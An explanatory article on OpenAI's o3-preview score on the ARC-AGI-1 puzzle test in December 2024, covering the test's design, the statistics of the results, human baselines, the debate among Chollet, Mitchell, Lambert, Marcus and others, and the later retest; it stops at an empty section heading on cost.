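# OpenAI's o3 score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 and the dispute over its meaning

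## The ARC-AGI-1 test and what o3 scored

o3 is a reasoning model from OpenAI, that is, a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests for AI systems, announced that an unreleased version of o3 had scored 75.7% on a test called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. The test consists of coloured-grid puzzles that people can mostly solve without practice, and it had resisted AI systems for five years. François Chollet, the researcher who made it, called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as a system that learns as efficiently as a human. Critics pointed to the model's training on some of the test's published puzzles, to the cost of the run, and to how little anyone outside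 OpenAI knew about the way it reached its answers.

The model that ARC Prize tested is now called o3-preview. OpenAI confirmed for ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the o3 it released in April 2025 is a different model. Reasoning models have since scored so close to the maximum that *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, and ARC Prize has released two successors to the test. People still disagree about what the first high score showed.

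### How a task works

Each puzzle, or task, contains a few pairs of grids and at least one grid without a partner. In every pair the second grid follows from the first by a rule that nobody states. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the missing grid. ARC Prize's *Official Guide* gives a tiny example, in which the numbers stand for colours, 0 is the background, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row:

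| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the whole grid with the colour of its single coloured cell, so the answer is four 8s. Even this task can't be solved by copying a demonstration, because none of them contains colour 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right.

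Most tasks are much bigger. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and a task usually has about three demonstrations. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the test, includes one task that involves completing a symmetrical pattern, another that involves extending a diagonal line that rebounds off a red obstacle, and a third that involves finding the most common shape. The solver also has to choose the height and width of the output grid before filling it in.

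A single wrong cell makes an answer wrong, even in a grid of several hundred cells. ARC Prize allows two answers per test grid and gives credit if either is right, whereas Chollet's original rules allowed three. A few tasks have more than one test grid, and a solver that gets one of two right earns half the credit, so a score on 100 tasks can be 75.7%.

### What Chollet designed it to measure

Chollet built the test because he objected to how researchers measured progress in AI. They measured skill at particular tasks, such as chess, but developers can produce that skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in a person, who had to use that intelligence to learn the game, but not in a program, whose skill may come from its programmers' intelligence.

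He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure is how much skill a system gains at tasks it did not know in advance, relative to its starting knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet's formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates. For the small grids above, the skill program is the procedure "fill everything with the one colour present". ARC-AGI-1 is meant to measure the step that requires intelligence, which is working out that procedure from three examples rather than running it.

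The distinction resembles an older one in psychology, from Raymond Cattell's theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without learned solutions. Crystallized intelligence consists of facts and skills already learned. Chollet wanted to test only fluid intelligence, so he gave every task its own rule and kept out language, pictures of real objects and anything else a person has to be taught. The tasks rely only on a few assumptions that developmental psychologists attribute to infants: that objects persist and touch, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have symmetry, position and an inside and outside.

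Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence takes account of knowledge and experience. He listed computing, time and energy only as quantities that other researchers might want to add. ARC Prize gave efficiency more weight when it launched its competition. Its first-day update, ARC Prize (2024), defended tight limits on computing by arguing that without them a brute-force search could pass for intelligence. A very expensive high score is therefore less of a problem for Chollet's definition than for the competition's rules.

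Chollet also wrote that nobody had yet established the test's validity, meaning whether a high score predicts success at anything else. He warned that the tasks might share enough concepts for unintelligent shortcuts to work.

### The task sets and the prize rules

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists four sets of tasks, roughly a thousand tasks in all. The public training set has 400 easier tasks for developers to learn from, and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones for checking their systems. Anyone can download both. A private set of 100 tasks determines the competition results. The semi-private set, created in mid-2024, also has 100 tasks.

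The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained the reason for this last set in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, written the day after the announcement. Many people wanted to test commercial models, but those models run on their makers' servers, so testing one means sending the puzzles to the company. The organisers did not want to give the private tasks to companies that might train on them, so they set aside a separate hundred that they were willing to expose. The set is called "semi-private" because ARC Prize has never published the tasks, but every company whose model is tested receives them.

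The same arrangement made o3-preview ineligible for the grand prize, then $600,000 for a score of 85% on the private set. An entry had to run on the competition's machines within 12 hours, without internet access, and its makers had to publish the code. o3-preview ran only on OpenAI's servers. It was eligible for a secondary leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which admits commercial models within a spending limit of $10,000, and its cheaper run took first place there. No one won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), although the competition had moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 by 2025.

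### The scores

ARC Prize ran o3 on two of the four sets, each at two levels of computing that OpenAI chose. Before submitting its answers to each task, the model generated six samples, or separate attempts, in the run ARC Prize calls "high-efficiency" and 1,024 in the one it calls "low-efficiency". The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

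| Task set | Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private | 100 | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

On the semi-private set, the larger run used about 57 million tokens per task, 170 times as many as the smaller run. On the public evaluation set the ratio was only about 86, even though each run used the same number of samples as on the semi-private set. ARC Prize gives no reason for the difference.

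The test set had only 100 tasks, so by chance it could have been slightly easier or harder for the model than another 100 of the same sort. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. This is √(0.757 × 0.243/100), or 4.3 percentage points, for the six-sample run and √(0.875 × 0.125/100), or 3.3 points, for the 1,024-sample run. The usual rough margin of two standard errors either way gives a range of about 67% to 84% for the first run and 81% to 94% for the second. These ranges are approximate because the formula assumes the tasks were drawn at random, but ARC Prize selected them by hand.

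The 87.5% that many people took as clearing the 85% bar is less than one standard error above it, and 100 tasks are too few to tell whether the model's underlying success rate was above or below the bar. In any case, the bar applied to the private set, on which o3-preview was never tested. The public evaluation set is four times as large, and its standard errors are smaller, at 1.9 and 1.4 points. The 91.5% score on that set is therefore clearly above 85%, but its tasks had been on the internet for five years.

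Comparing scores on the two sets doesn't show whether that exposure helped o3-preview. The model did better on the published tasks in both runs, by 7 points and by 4, but with so few semi-private tasks these gaps are roughly 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors, too small to establish or rule out that the published tasks were easier for it.

### Earlier scores

Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few to support strong conclusions. That seems right about whether o3 can really exceed 85%, but it is too pessimistic about the comparison with earlier systems, because o3's lead over them is much larger than its margin over 85%.

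The cleanest comparisons are on the semi-private set. o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, scored 20.5%, 31% and 35% at its low, medium and high settings, according to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). The best verified result by any system before o3-preview was 53.6%, from a program by Jeremy Berman, which ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two days before the o3 announcement. o3-preview's 75.7% was 22 points higher, a gap of more than three standard errors of the difference and too large to be explained by sampling luck.

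ARC Prize reports that plain language models scored 0% in 2020 (GPT-3) and 5% in 2024 (GPT-4o). It does not say which task set these scores come from. They may come from different tasks, since the semi-private set did not exist in 2020, but this hardly matters when both scores are so low.

Competition entries were tested on the private set, with much tighter limits on computing. The 2020 winner scored about 20% by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the demonstrations. By 2023 the best entries had reached about 35%, and in 2024 the top score rose to 53.5%, helped by test-time training, in which a model briefly retrains on each task's demonstrations before answering it.

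In the December 2024 post that announced o3-preview's score, ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private set. This is the hardest figure to reconcile with the view that o3-preview's score was in a class of its own. The ensemble pooled many fairly specialised programs, each good at some of the tasks. No single program came near 81%, and ARC Prize doubts in its own guide that such combinations would carry over to tasks outside the public sets. Chollet still took the ensemble's score as a sign that the test was becoming less useful.

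### What counts as human level

In its announcement, ARC Prize described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. Whether o3 was approaching that level or had long since passed it depends on the people it is compared with, the tasks used, and the number of tries allowed.

The figure of about 85% for human performance that circulated at the time comes from *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 95 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person ten tasks with three attempts at each. The average score was 83.8%. But the study's 40 tasks came from the easier public training set, and the researchers chose only tasks with a single test grid and an output no larger than 15 by 15. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 57.5% of the same 40 tasks, nearly three times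 its score on the private set. Part of that difference may be because its author had access to the training tasks while developing it, but the result gives little reason to think the 40 tasks were typical of the harder sets.

ARC Prize made the same mistake when it launched the 2024 competition, equating the 85% target with average human performance on the public evaluation set. A day later it withdrew the claim, noting that researchers had tested people only on the training tasks, and called the target "somewhat arbitrary".

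*H-ARC*, published in September 2024, gave better estimates of human performance. LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 people across the 800 public tasks, with about ten people attempting each evaluation task. Given three attempts at each task, participants solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number ARC Prize allows machines, the average on the evaluation tasks was 60.2%. About a quarter of the participants given evaluation tasks dropped out before finishing, and depending on how they would have done, the two-attempt average could lie between 52.4% and 65.4%.

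Even in its cheaper run, o3-preview scored 82.8% on the public evaluation set, well above this human average. The human participants had a small advantage because they learned whether their first answer was wrong before trying again, while a competition entry submits both answers together. But they were crowd workers paid a flat $10 with a possible $1 bonus, and one in six solved none of the evaluation tasks they tried. LeGris and colleagues caution that the averages show how paid internet workers typically perform at that rate of pay, rather than what people are capable of.

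To measure what people can do, the researchers counted the tasks that at least one participant had solved, which were 790 of the 800, or 98.8%. On the evaluation tasks alone, the figure was 97.8% within two attempts. o3-preview fell short of that standard even with 1,024 samples per task, but the standard is a generous measure of one person's ability because it credits a pool of ten people whenever any one of them succeeds. Neither study used the semi-private set, so there is no direct human average to compare with the two headline scores.

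## What Chollet and his critics said the score showed

Chollet used much of his ARC Prize announcement to explain why o3-preview had succeeded where earlier models failed. His explanation depends on a theory of what ordinary language models lack, and some of his critics used the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of these programs, and the model applies it to the input. With enough training data, the model can become good at almost anything, but it cannot solve a task that none of its stored programs fits. Every ARC-AGI-1 task is meant to require a program the model has not stored, which is how Chollet explains GPT-4o's score of 5%.

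On this account, solving an unfamiliar task requires a stock of reusable parts and a way to combine them into a new program on the spot. If the task is to fill a grid with its one colour, the parts might be "find the coloured cell" and "fill a region", and the new program runs the first and then the second. Chollet thought language models had more than enough parts but could not combine them, and he credited o3 with doing so. In his view, o3's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, is the new program, written in ordinary language instead of code. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains to find one that works. This is why he called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and argued that extra computing could never have got GPT-4 to the same result.

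The history of the scores supports Chollet. Larger models had barely raised the score over several years, and then models trained to reason at length raised it sharply within months. But Chollet also mentions in the same post that simple enumeration of programs had reached up to 50% years earlier, so by his own reckoning a system can get half the tasks right with no fluid intelligence. Whether o3's 75.7% shows any fluid intelligence depends on how o3 reached its answers, and Chollet admitted he could only speculate about that.

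Chollet declined to describe o3 as AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even the larger run missed puzzles that people find straightforward. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

He also saw two weaknesses in the method he attributed to o3. First, its programs are written in English, so a computer can't test them by running them on the demonstrations and checking the resulting grids, as it could with code. Another model has to judge whether a program looks right, and that model may be wrong on unfamiliar tasks. Second, Chollet believed o3 needed examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled, whereas AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself.

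The second of these worries soon looked less serious. In January 2025 ARC Prize tested R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained purely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1-Zero scored 14% without any human-labelled reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1, which had some, scored 15.8%. R1-Zero's result shows that a model can learn to reason about these puzzles at a modest level without the labels. Both models scored far below o3-preview, however, so the comparison can't show how OpenAI trained its model.

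Chollet's claims about ARC became more modest. In 2019 he suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence. He called this highly speculative and compared it with the computer scientist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in broad cognitive abilities. On 6 January 2025, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. He wrote that passing it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how intelligent a system is or how close it is to a human.

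This is compatible with his December verdict, since going from none of an ability to a little can be a breakthrough. But it is much less than he had hoped for in 2019. The claim is also hard to test, because GPT-4o scored above zero too and Chollet named no score at which fluid intelligence begins.

A year later Chollet still held the same view, with a new qualification. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, but only within domains covered by their training, and that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. They also suspected that newer models did well on ARC-AGI partly because they had absorbed so much ARC data. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's standard colour names in its reasoning when the prompt contained only numbers. They could not tell how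 much the data had helped.

### Pfister and Jud: mass trial of known operations

Pfister and Jud (2025), two researchers at Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted earlier ARC competitions, denied that o3's score was due to intelligence at all. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, they attributed it to stored knowledge and computing power, which together allowed an effective search through possible solutions.

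Pfister and Jud argue that solving a problem usually involves finding a useful way to represent it and then finding the best solution within that representation. Someone planning a long journey might first decide to treat it as a problem of minimising money and time, and then compare how much of each the possible routes take. They consider the first step much harder, but ARC tasks don't require it, because the rule is always a combination of a small set of operations, such as mirroring or recolouring. The solver only has to find the right combination.

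The demonstrations make this easier still, because a solver can test any candidate rule on them before it submits an answer. A program can try enormous numbers of combinations and keep one that reproduces the demonstrations. Most problems outside mathematics don't allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try out wrong manoeuvres. Simulation helps only where people already understand the domain well enough to simulate it.

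Much of this is right as a criticism of the test. The old enumeration programs support it, and so does an entry by Ryan Greenblatt, discussed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), that scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs per task. The same model scored 5% when it answered directly, so large-scale trial and error can account for a good part of the score. Chollet's 2019 paper sketched a solver of this type, which would generate candidate programs, rank them and submit the best three. He expected the hard part to be designing a programming language able to express every possible task.

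Pfister and Jud go too far, however, when they write that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every demonstration. In the small grids from the previous section, the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" fits all three demonstrations, but the coloured cell in the test grid is on the right, so the rule produces a blank grid. The solver has to choose among the rules that fit. Pfister and Jud would have it choose the simplest, but Chollet had predicted that this would not be enough.

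Their inference from the test to o3 is weaker. They did not observe o3. For its method they rely on a passage where Chollet describes a search through an enormous number of paths, and they leave out his warning that he was speculating. If o3-preview instead chose its answers by a vote among its samples, as Mitchell understood it did, it did not work the way they describe. A mass trial with a reliable checker needs only one success in a thousand attempts, while a vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. The smaller run also reached 75.7% with six samples per task, hardly a mass trial, although each sample was long enough to contain many discarded ideas.

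In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the psychologist Herbert Roitblat (2025) argued that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. His example for ARC is unconvincing, because he imagines people labelling every possible grid pattern that fits the test's constraints, and even a 3-by-3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. But his logic is sound, and it applies to both sides. The score can't establish whether o3 recombined knowledge, as Chollet believed, or merely tried things until something worked.

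Pfister and Jud also disagree with Chollet less than it appears. They say intelligence is a matter of degree, and that an agent has more of it the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge. They also concede that language models seem to have some capacity for abstraction and reasoning, though an unreliable one. By their definition, o3 would seem to have a little intelligence, which is close to what Chollet was saying by January 2025.

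### Mitchell: the test's assumptions

Mitchell was impressed by the result but thought it undermined what had made the test attractive. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she listed three assumptions: a solver should need little or no training on ARC puzzles, no demonstrations beyond the few in each task, and little computing. The best competition entries of 2024 had already violated all three by generating extra training puzzles, multiplying each task's demonstrations and producing large numbers of candidate answers.

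o3-preview's violations were different. OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and the larger run used a great deal of computing. As far as Mitchell could tell, though, OpenAI had not added artificial training puzzles or extra demonstrations. The training was also less of a breach than her list suggests. Chollet's 2019 rules gave every solver the whole public training set, partly so that programs could pick up the basic concepts the puzzles rely on. Her point about computing is an objection to the larger run more than to the smaller one.

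Mitchell had first complained on social media that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She withdrew the phrase in her article because a trained language model generates each attempt and does not try possibilities blindly. She preferred "heuristic search", a search that uses an imperfect but useful guide to choose where to look.

She compared o3 with two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training. It looked ahead through huge numbers of moves and rated the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. DeepMind's AlphaGo trained its neural networks by playing Go against itself, then used them during a game to decide which lines of play to examine. Like AlphaGo, o1 and o3 need a lot of computing both in training and in use. "Brute force" was the wrong term because AlphaGo's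 search was effective largely due to what its networks had learned. The comparison doesn't settle how general o3's abilities are, since AlphaGo learned only Go.

Mitchell most wanted to know about that generality. She values abstraction because it lets people recognise new situations quickly and flexibly. A system that solves one puzzle about shapes may not have a concept of shape that it can use elsewhere. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game *Breakout* extremely well, but whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which actions went with which patterns of pixels, without learning the concept of a paddle. She proposed checking o3 for the same weakness by testing it on variations of the puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings, as she and her colleagues later did with reasoning models.

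### The dispute over tree search

Chollet guessed that o3 worked somewhat like AlphaZero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. o3 would start a chain of thought, branch into several possible next steps, have an evaluator model rate them, and put more effort into the promising branches. This would let it abandon a bad line of thought before completing it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected this on the day of the announcement. He argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that o3 was a single language model that writes each chain of thought from beginning to end. To use more computing, OpenAI would run the model many times on the same puzzle and take the most common answer. The model might still revise its reasoning within a chain, but no separate program would direct it.

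Lambert had some evidence that o3 did not use tree search. OpenAI's charts for o1 had included results from majority votes among 64 samples, and ARC Prize had reported sample counts for o3-preview. Dividing the total tokens by the number of samples gave about 55,000 per attempt, a plausible length for one uninterrupted chain of reasoning. o3 had also appeared only three months after o1, so he thought the simplest explanation was that it used the same method on a larger scale. The only support he knew of for tree search was hearsay.

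According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o-series models as still "just" language models and attributed o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning. Any resemblance he saw to AlphaGo was in the training, where the model had clear goals to practise against.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave more detail, though about programming contests and not ARC. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI had built a special version of o1 with a hand-designed procedure that generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped them by their behaviour on test inputs, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points. An early version of o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold. For o3,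 OpenAI took 1,024 samples per problem and simply submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computing.

According to the same document, o3 checked its own work by running its code on sample cases. On difficult problems, it often also wrote a second, simpler but slower solution to compare with the first. OpenAI says these behaviors emerged from reinforcement learning. If o3-preview could do something similar with grids, Chollet's worry about unexecuted programs would be much weaker, but ARC Prize did not say in its announcement whether the model could run code during the test.

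ARC Prize kept the search hypothesis for a time. Its January 2025 analysis of DeepSeek's models still listed o3-preview as using both search (parallel exploration of individual reasoning steps) and sampling of whole chains of thought, though ARC Prize acknowledged that this was speculation. In April, ARC Prize noted that the released o3 scored 53%, well above the roughly 30% at which it said systems with a single chain of thought usually level off. It suggested better sampling as one possible explanation, but again said this was speculative.

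Lambert's account is more likely. It fits the token counts, McAleese's description and OpenAI's account of o3 in programming, and nobody has produced direct evidence of a tree search. But OpenAI has not published how it ran the ARC test, and Mitchell declined to choose between the two views at the time.

Chollet's theory depends less on whether o3 uses tree search than his critics might suppose. Chollet and colleagues now treat a single chain of thought as a program, and they cite models correcting themselves partway through as a sign of exploration and checking. On that view, o3 can search without a tree by writing out an idea, checking it and trying another if it fails. If o3 doesn't use tree search, Pfister and Jud's argument is weakened more, because their claim about o3 relied on Chollet's picture of a vast search.

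### Whether search can count as fluid reasoning

Reasoning can involve search. People working on one of these puzzles also try a rule, notice that it fails on the second demonstration and look for another. The disagreement is about how much search is compatible with intelligence, which depends on how intelligence is defined.

In simplified form, Chollet's 2019 formula gives a system the following credit for each task, which he then averages over many tasks:

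skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task and asks what fraction of it someone would still have to work out if they already had the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the demonstrations. If the system starts out with the solution, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for solving the task.

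This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so o3-preview would get the same credit for an answer whether it needed six samples or 1,024. So would a program that blindly tried every combination of a few basic operations, provided it eventually chose the right one. Few people would call that program intelligent, which is a good reason to include the amount of computation in the definition, as Chollet allowed others to do. Practice on similar puzzles does reduce the credit, both by adding to the system's prior knowledge and by lowering the generalisation difficulty of any task whose solution it partly supplies. Under Chollet's definition, what o3 had learned beforehand should therefore matter more than how long it searched.

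o3 fares worse under Pfister and Jud's definition of intelligence, which counts both efficiency and knowledge. The definition also requires success in many different worlds, and ARC-AGI-1's coloured grids are only one, so even a perfect score achieved cheaply would count for little.

Mitchell was asking whether a model has abstractions it can reuse, and the amount of search matters less to that question than her remarks about computing suggest. If a model needs a thousand attempts to discover that a line continues until it meets an obstacle, but can then use that idea in a different kind of puzzle, it has the abstraction. It would lack the abstraction if it could no longer apply the rule after someone changed the colours, even if it had found the rule at once.

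## How much training on the public tasks and computing contributed

o3-preview had practised on ARC puzzles before ARC Prize tested it, and it spent far more computing on each one than earlier models had. Nobody outside OpenAI could switch the training off to see what difference it made. The published figures still put some limits on how much the training and the computing can explain.

### What OpenAI disclosed about training

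The figure of 300 practice tasks comes from OpenAI, which told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize reported this in its December 2024 announcement and said that OpenAI had shared no further details. It also said that it had not yet tested a version without the ARC training. ARC Prize has updated the post at least three times since, most recently in December 2025, but has not added such a test. In April 2025, it described the training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which, taken literally, would include tasks from the public evaluation set. The December 2024 wording is more specific, and ARC Prize has not withdrawn it.

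ARC Prize's current testing policy lets anyone train on the public tasks and sets no limit on the computing or money spent on training a model before the test. Because every task has its own rule, studying the public ones should not reveal the answers to the test. Competition entrants also train on the public tasks, so doing the same gave o3-preview no unfair advantage.

o3-preview had trained on 300 solved tasks, while the people LeGris and colleagues tested had not studied any such set first. Those people had a lifetime of experience looking at shapes, and some of o3-preview's training may only have made up for its lack of that experience. But people can take the test without studying solved tasks, and nobody knows how well o3-preview would have done that way.

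The comparison with earlier OpenAI models has a similar weakness. GPT-4o and o1 took the test without any known training of this kind, so the rise from o1's 35% to o3's 75.7% combines the effect of the ARC tasks with that of everything else OpenAI changed. The earlier models' training data probably included some ARC material too. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) warned that many leading language models had been trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, where solutions to the public evaluation tasks are available.

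### Marcus's criticism and the replies

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* (December 2024), complained mainly about how the score was presented. He accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules. But the broadcast announcing the score did not make the training clear, and he thought an average listener might have assumed that o3 had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would. He wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by saying that the company had not "targeted" the test. Altman's exact words are hard to make out. In one transcript he starts a denial, then says that OpenAI does target the benchmark, and then says "we didn't go do specific" before an inaudible word.

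OpenAI staff answered on social media. One wrote that the tested model was fully general, that the ARC tasks made up a tiny fraction of its training data, and that OpenAI had not tuned the finished model further for the test. Chollet said that the public training set is meant for preparing models for ARC. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial puzzles to raise the score.

If the staff were right, OpenAI did not build a special ARC-solving version of o3, but it is still unclear how much the 300 tasks helped. A tiny share of the data can have a large effect if a model is trained on it repeatedly by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not say whether it used the tasks this way. Training on exactly three quarters of the set suggests that OpenAI kept the rest to check progress, which is common practice, but this is a guess.

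A much smaller model gives some idea of what training on ARC data alone can achieve. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a model from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation set. Vakde says every concept needed for those tasks already appears in the training set. If so, 300 training tasks could have taught o3-preview most of the ideas it needed, though not how to combine them in a new task.

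The parallel with o3 is inexact because Vakde's model also learned from the demonstrations in the evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden, which OpenAI has not reported doing. Success on the public evaluation set also may not carry over to the semi-private set. The program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private set when ARC Prize ran it on both.

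Marcus also wanted to see results for o3 without the ARC training, which would have shown whether the model needed it. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that these would have been the best results to present. Marcus was right to press the point, since only OpenAI could have supplied a version of o3 without that training. He quoted Thom Wolf, co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who had hoped that a model nearing AGI would not need training on any particular task.

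He also complained that the charts from OpenAI and ARC Prize left out rival results, notably those from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, which he placed halfway between o1's and o3's. The complaint is fair, because the omission made the gain look nearly twice as large. o3's six-sample run beat o1's best score by 41 points but Berman's program by only 22.

### Whether OpenAI could have seen the test tasks

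Some commentators suggested that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize had run GPT-4o on those tasks when it opened the public leaderboard in 2024, and it later ran o1 on them, so the tasks had passed through OpenAI's servers. Someone with access to the logs could in principle have found them. The requests contained no answers, so OpenAI would have had to solve the tasks before training on the solutions.

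Nobody has produced evidence that the semi-private tasks leaked. ARC Prize now requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to keep the data, but it acknowledges that limited leakage over time is still possible. It also watches the gap between a model's public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap can indicate a leak. In the 2024 tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public evaluation set and 14% on the semi-private one. o3-preview's six-sample scores were also 7 percentage points apart, so the gap doesn't suggest that the model was unusually familiar with the semi-private tasks. With only 100 tasks, this check could easily miss a small leak.

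### The retest of released o3

When ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the same semi-private tasks in April 2025, it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 57%. At high effort, o3 returned 37 answers, 82% of them correct. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered tended to be the easier ones.

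Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, treated the retest as a failure to reproduce the December score. He quoted Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, who said that the high-effort test had used up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus also noted that the MIT laboratory had reached 61% the previous November, which would put it ahead of the released o3 "if the measures are the same". The measures differed because the MIT figure came from the public evaluation set, where o3-preview had scored 82.8%.

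ARC Prize eventually completed the high-effort run. Its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025) lists the score as 60.8%, at $0.50 per task. That is 15 points below o3-preview's six-sample run, a difference of more than two standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

It is tempting to attribute the 15 points to the missing ARC training, since OpenAI said that it had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI. But the two tests differed in other ways:

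- The released o3 is a different model, which can also take images as input.
- The released o3 did not have access to as much computing per question as o3-preview.
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.
- It had probably met ARC puzzles indirectly, because they are all over the internet.

Any of the first three could have lowered the score, and the fourth could have raised it. Marcus was right that customers could not buy the performance they had seen in December. The retest doesn't show that the December score was wrong, because ARC Prize tested a different system.

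The later model's 60.8% also gives a rough idea of how far OpenAI could get without training directly on the puzzles. It is 26 points above o1's best score, compared with 41 points for o3-preview's six-sample run. The later model may have had other improvements, so it is a poor stand-in for an o3-preview that hadn't trained on the puzzles. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that 300 practice puzzles account for most of o3-preview's lead over o1.

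### What more computing added

The effect of computing is easier to measure, because ARC Prize ran the same model at two levels of computing. Increasing the number of samples from six to 1,024 raised the semi-private score by 11.8 points and the public evaluation score by 8.7. The failure rate fell by about half on both sets. On the semi-private tasks, the score rose by an average of roughly 1.6 points for each doubling of the tokens.

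The six-sample run beat o1 by 41 points. Increasing the number of samples to a thousand, which drew most of the complaints about brute force, added much less. The six-sample run also used a lot of computing, at 335,000 tokens per task. ARC Prize published no score for a single sample, so it is unknown how much using six contributed to the 75.7% score.

Dividing tokens by samples, as Lambert did, gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both semi-private runs (335,000 / 6 and 57 million / 1,024), so the model made more attempts in the larger run, but of about the same average length. This fits repeated independent attempts, as does OpenAI's instruction to ARC Prize to set a number of samples as well as the usual level of reasoning effort. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per task against 1.3, about ten times as long for 170 times the tokens, so many of the attempts must have run in parallel.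 Each attempt could still have included a tree search, but the evidence doesn't require one.

The figures for the public evaluation set do not match in this way. They give about 46,000 tokens per sample in the six-sample run but only 23,000 in the 1,024-sample run. If the larger run had used 512 samples per task, it would have averaged 46,400 tokens per sample, almost the same as the smaller run. That could be a coincidence, and the semi-private figures are safer to reason from.

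### What the runs cost

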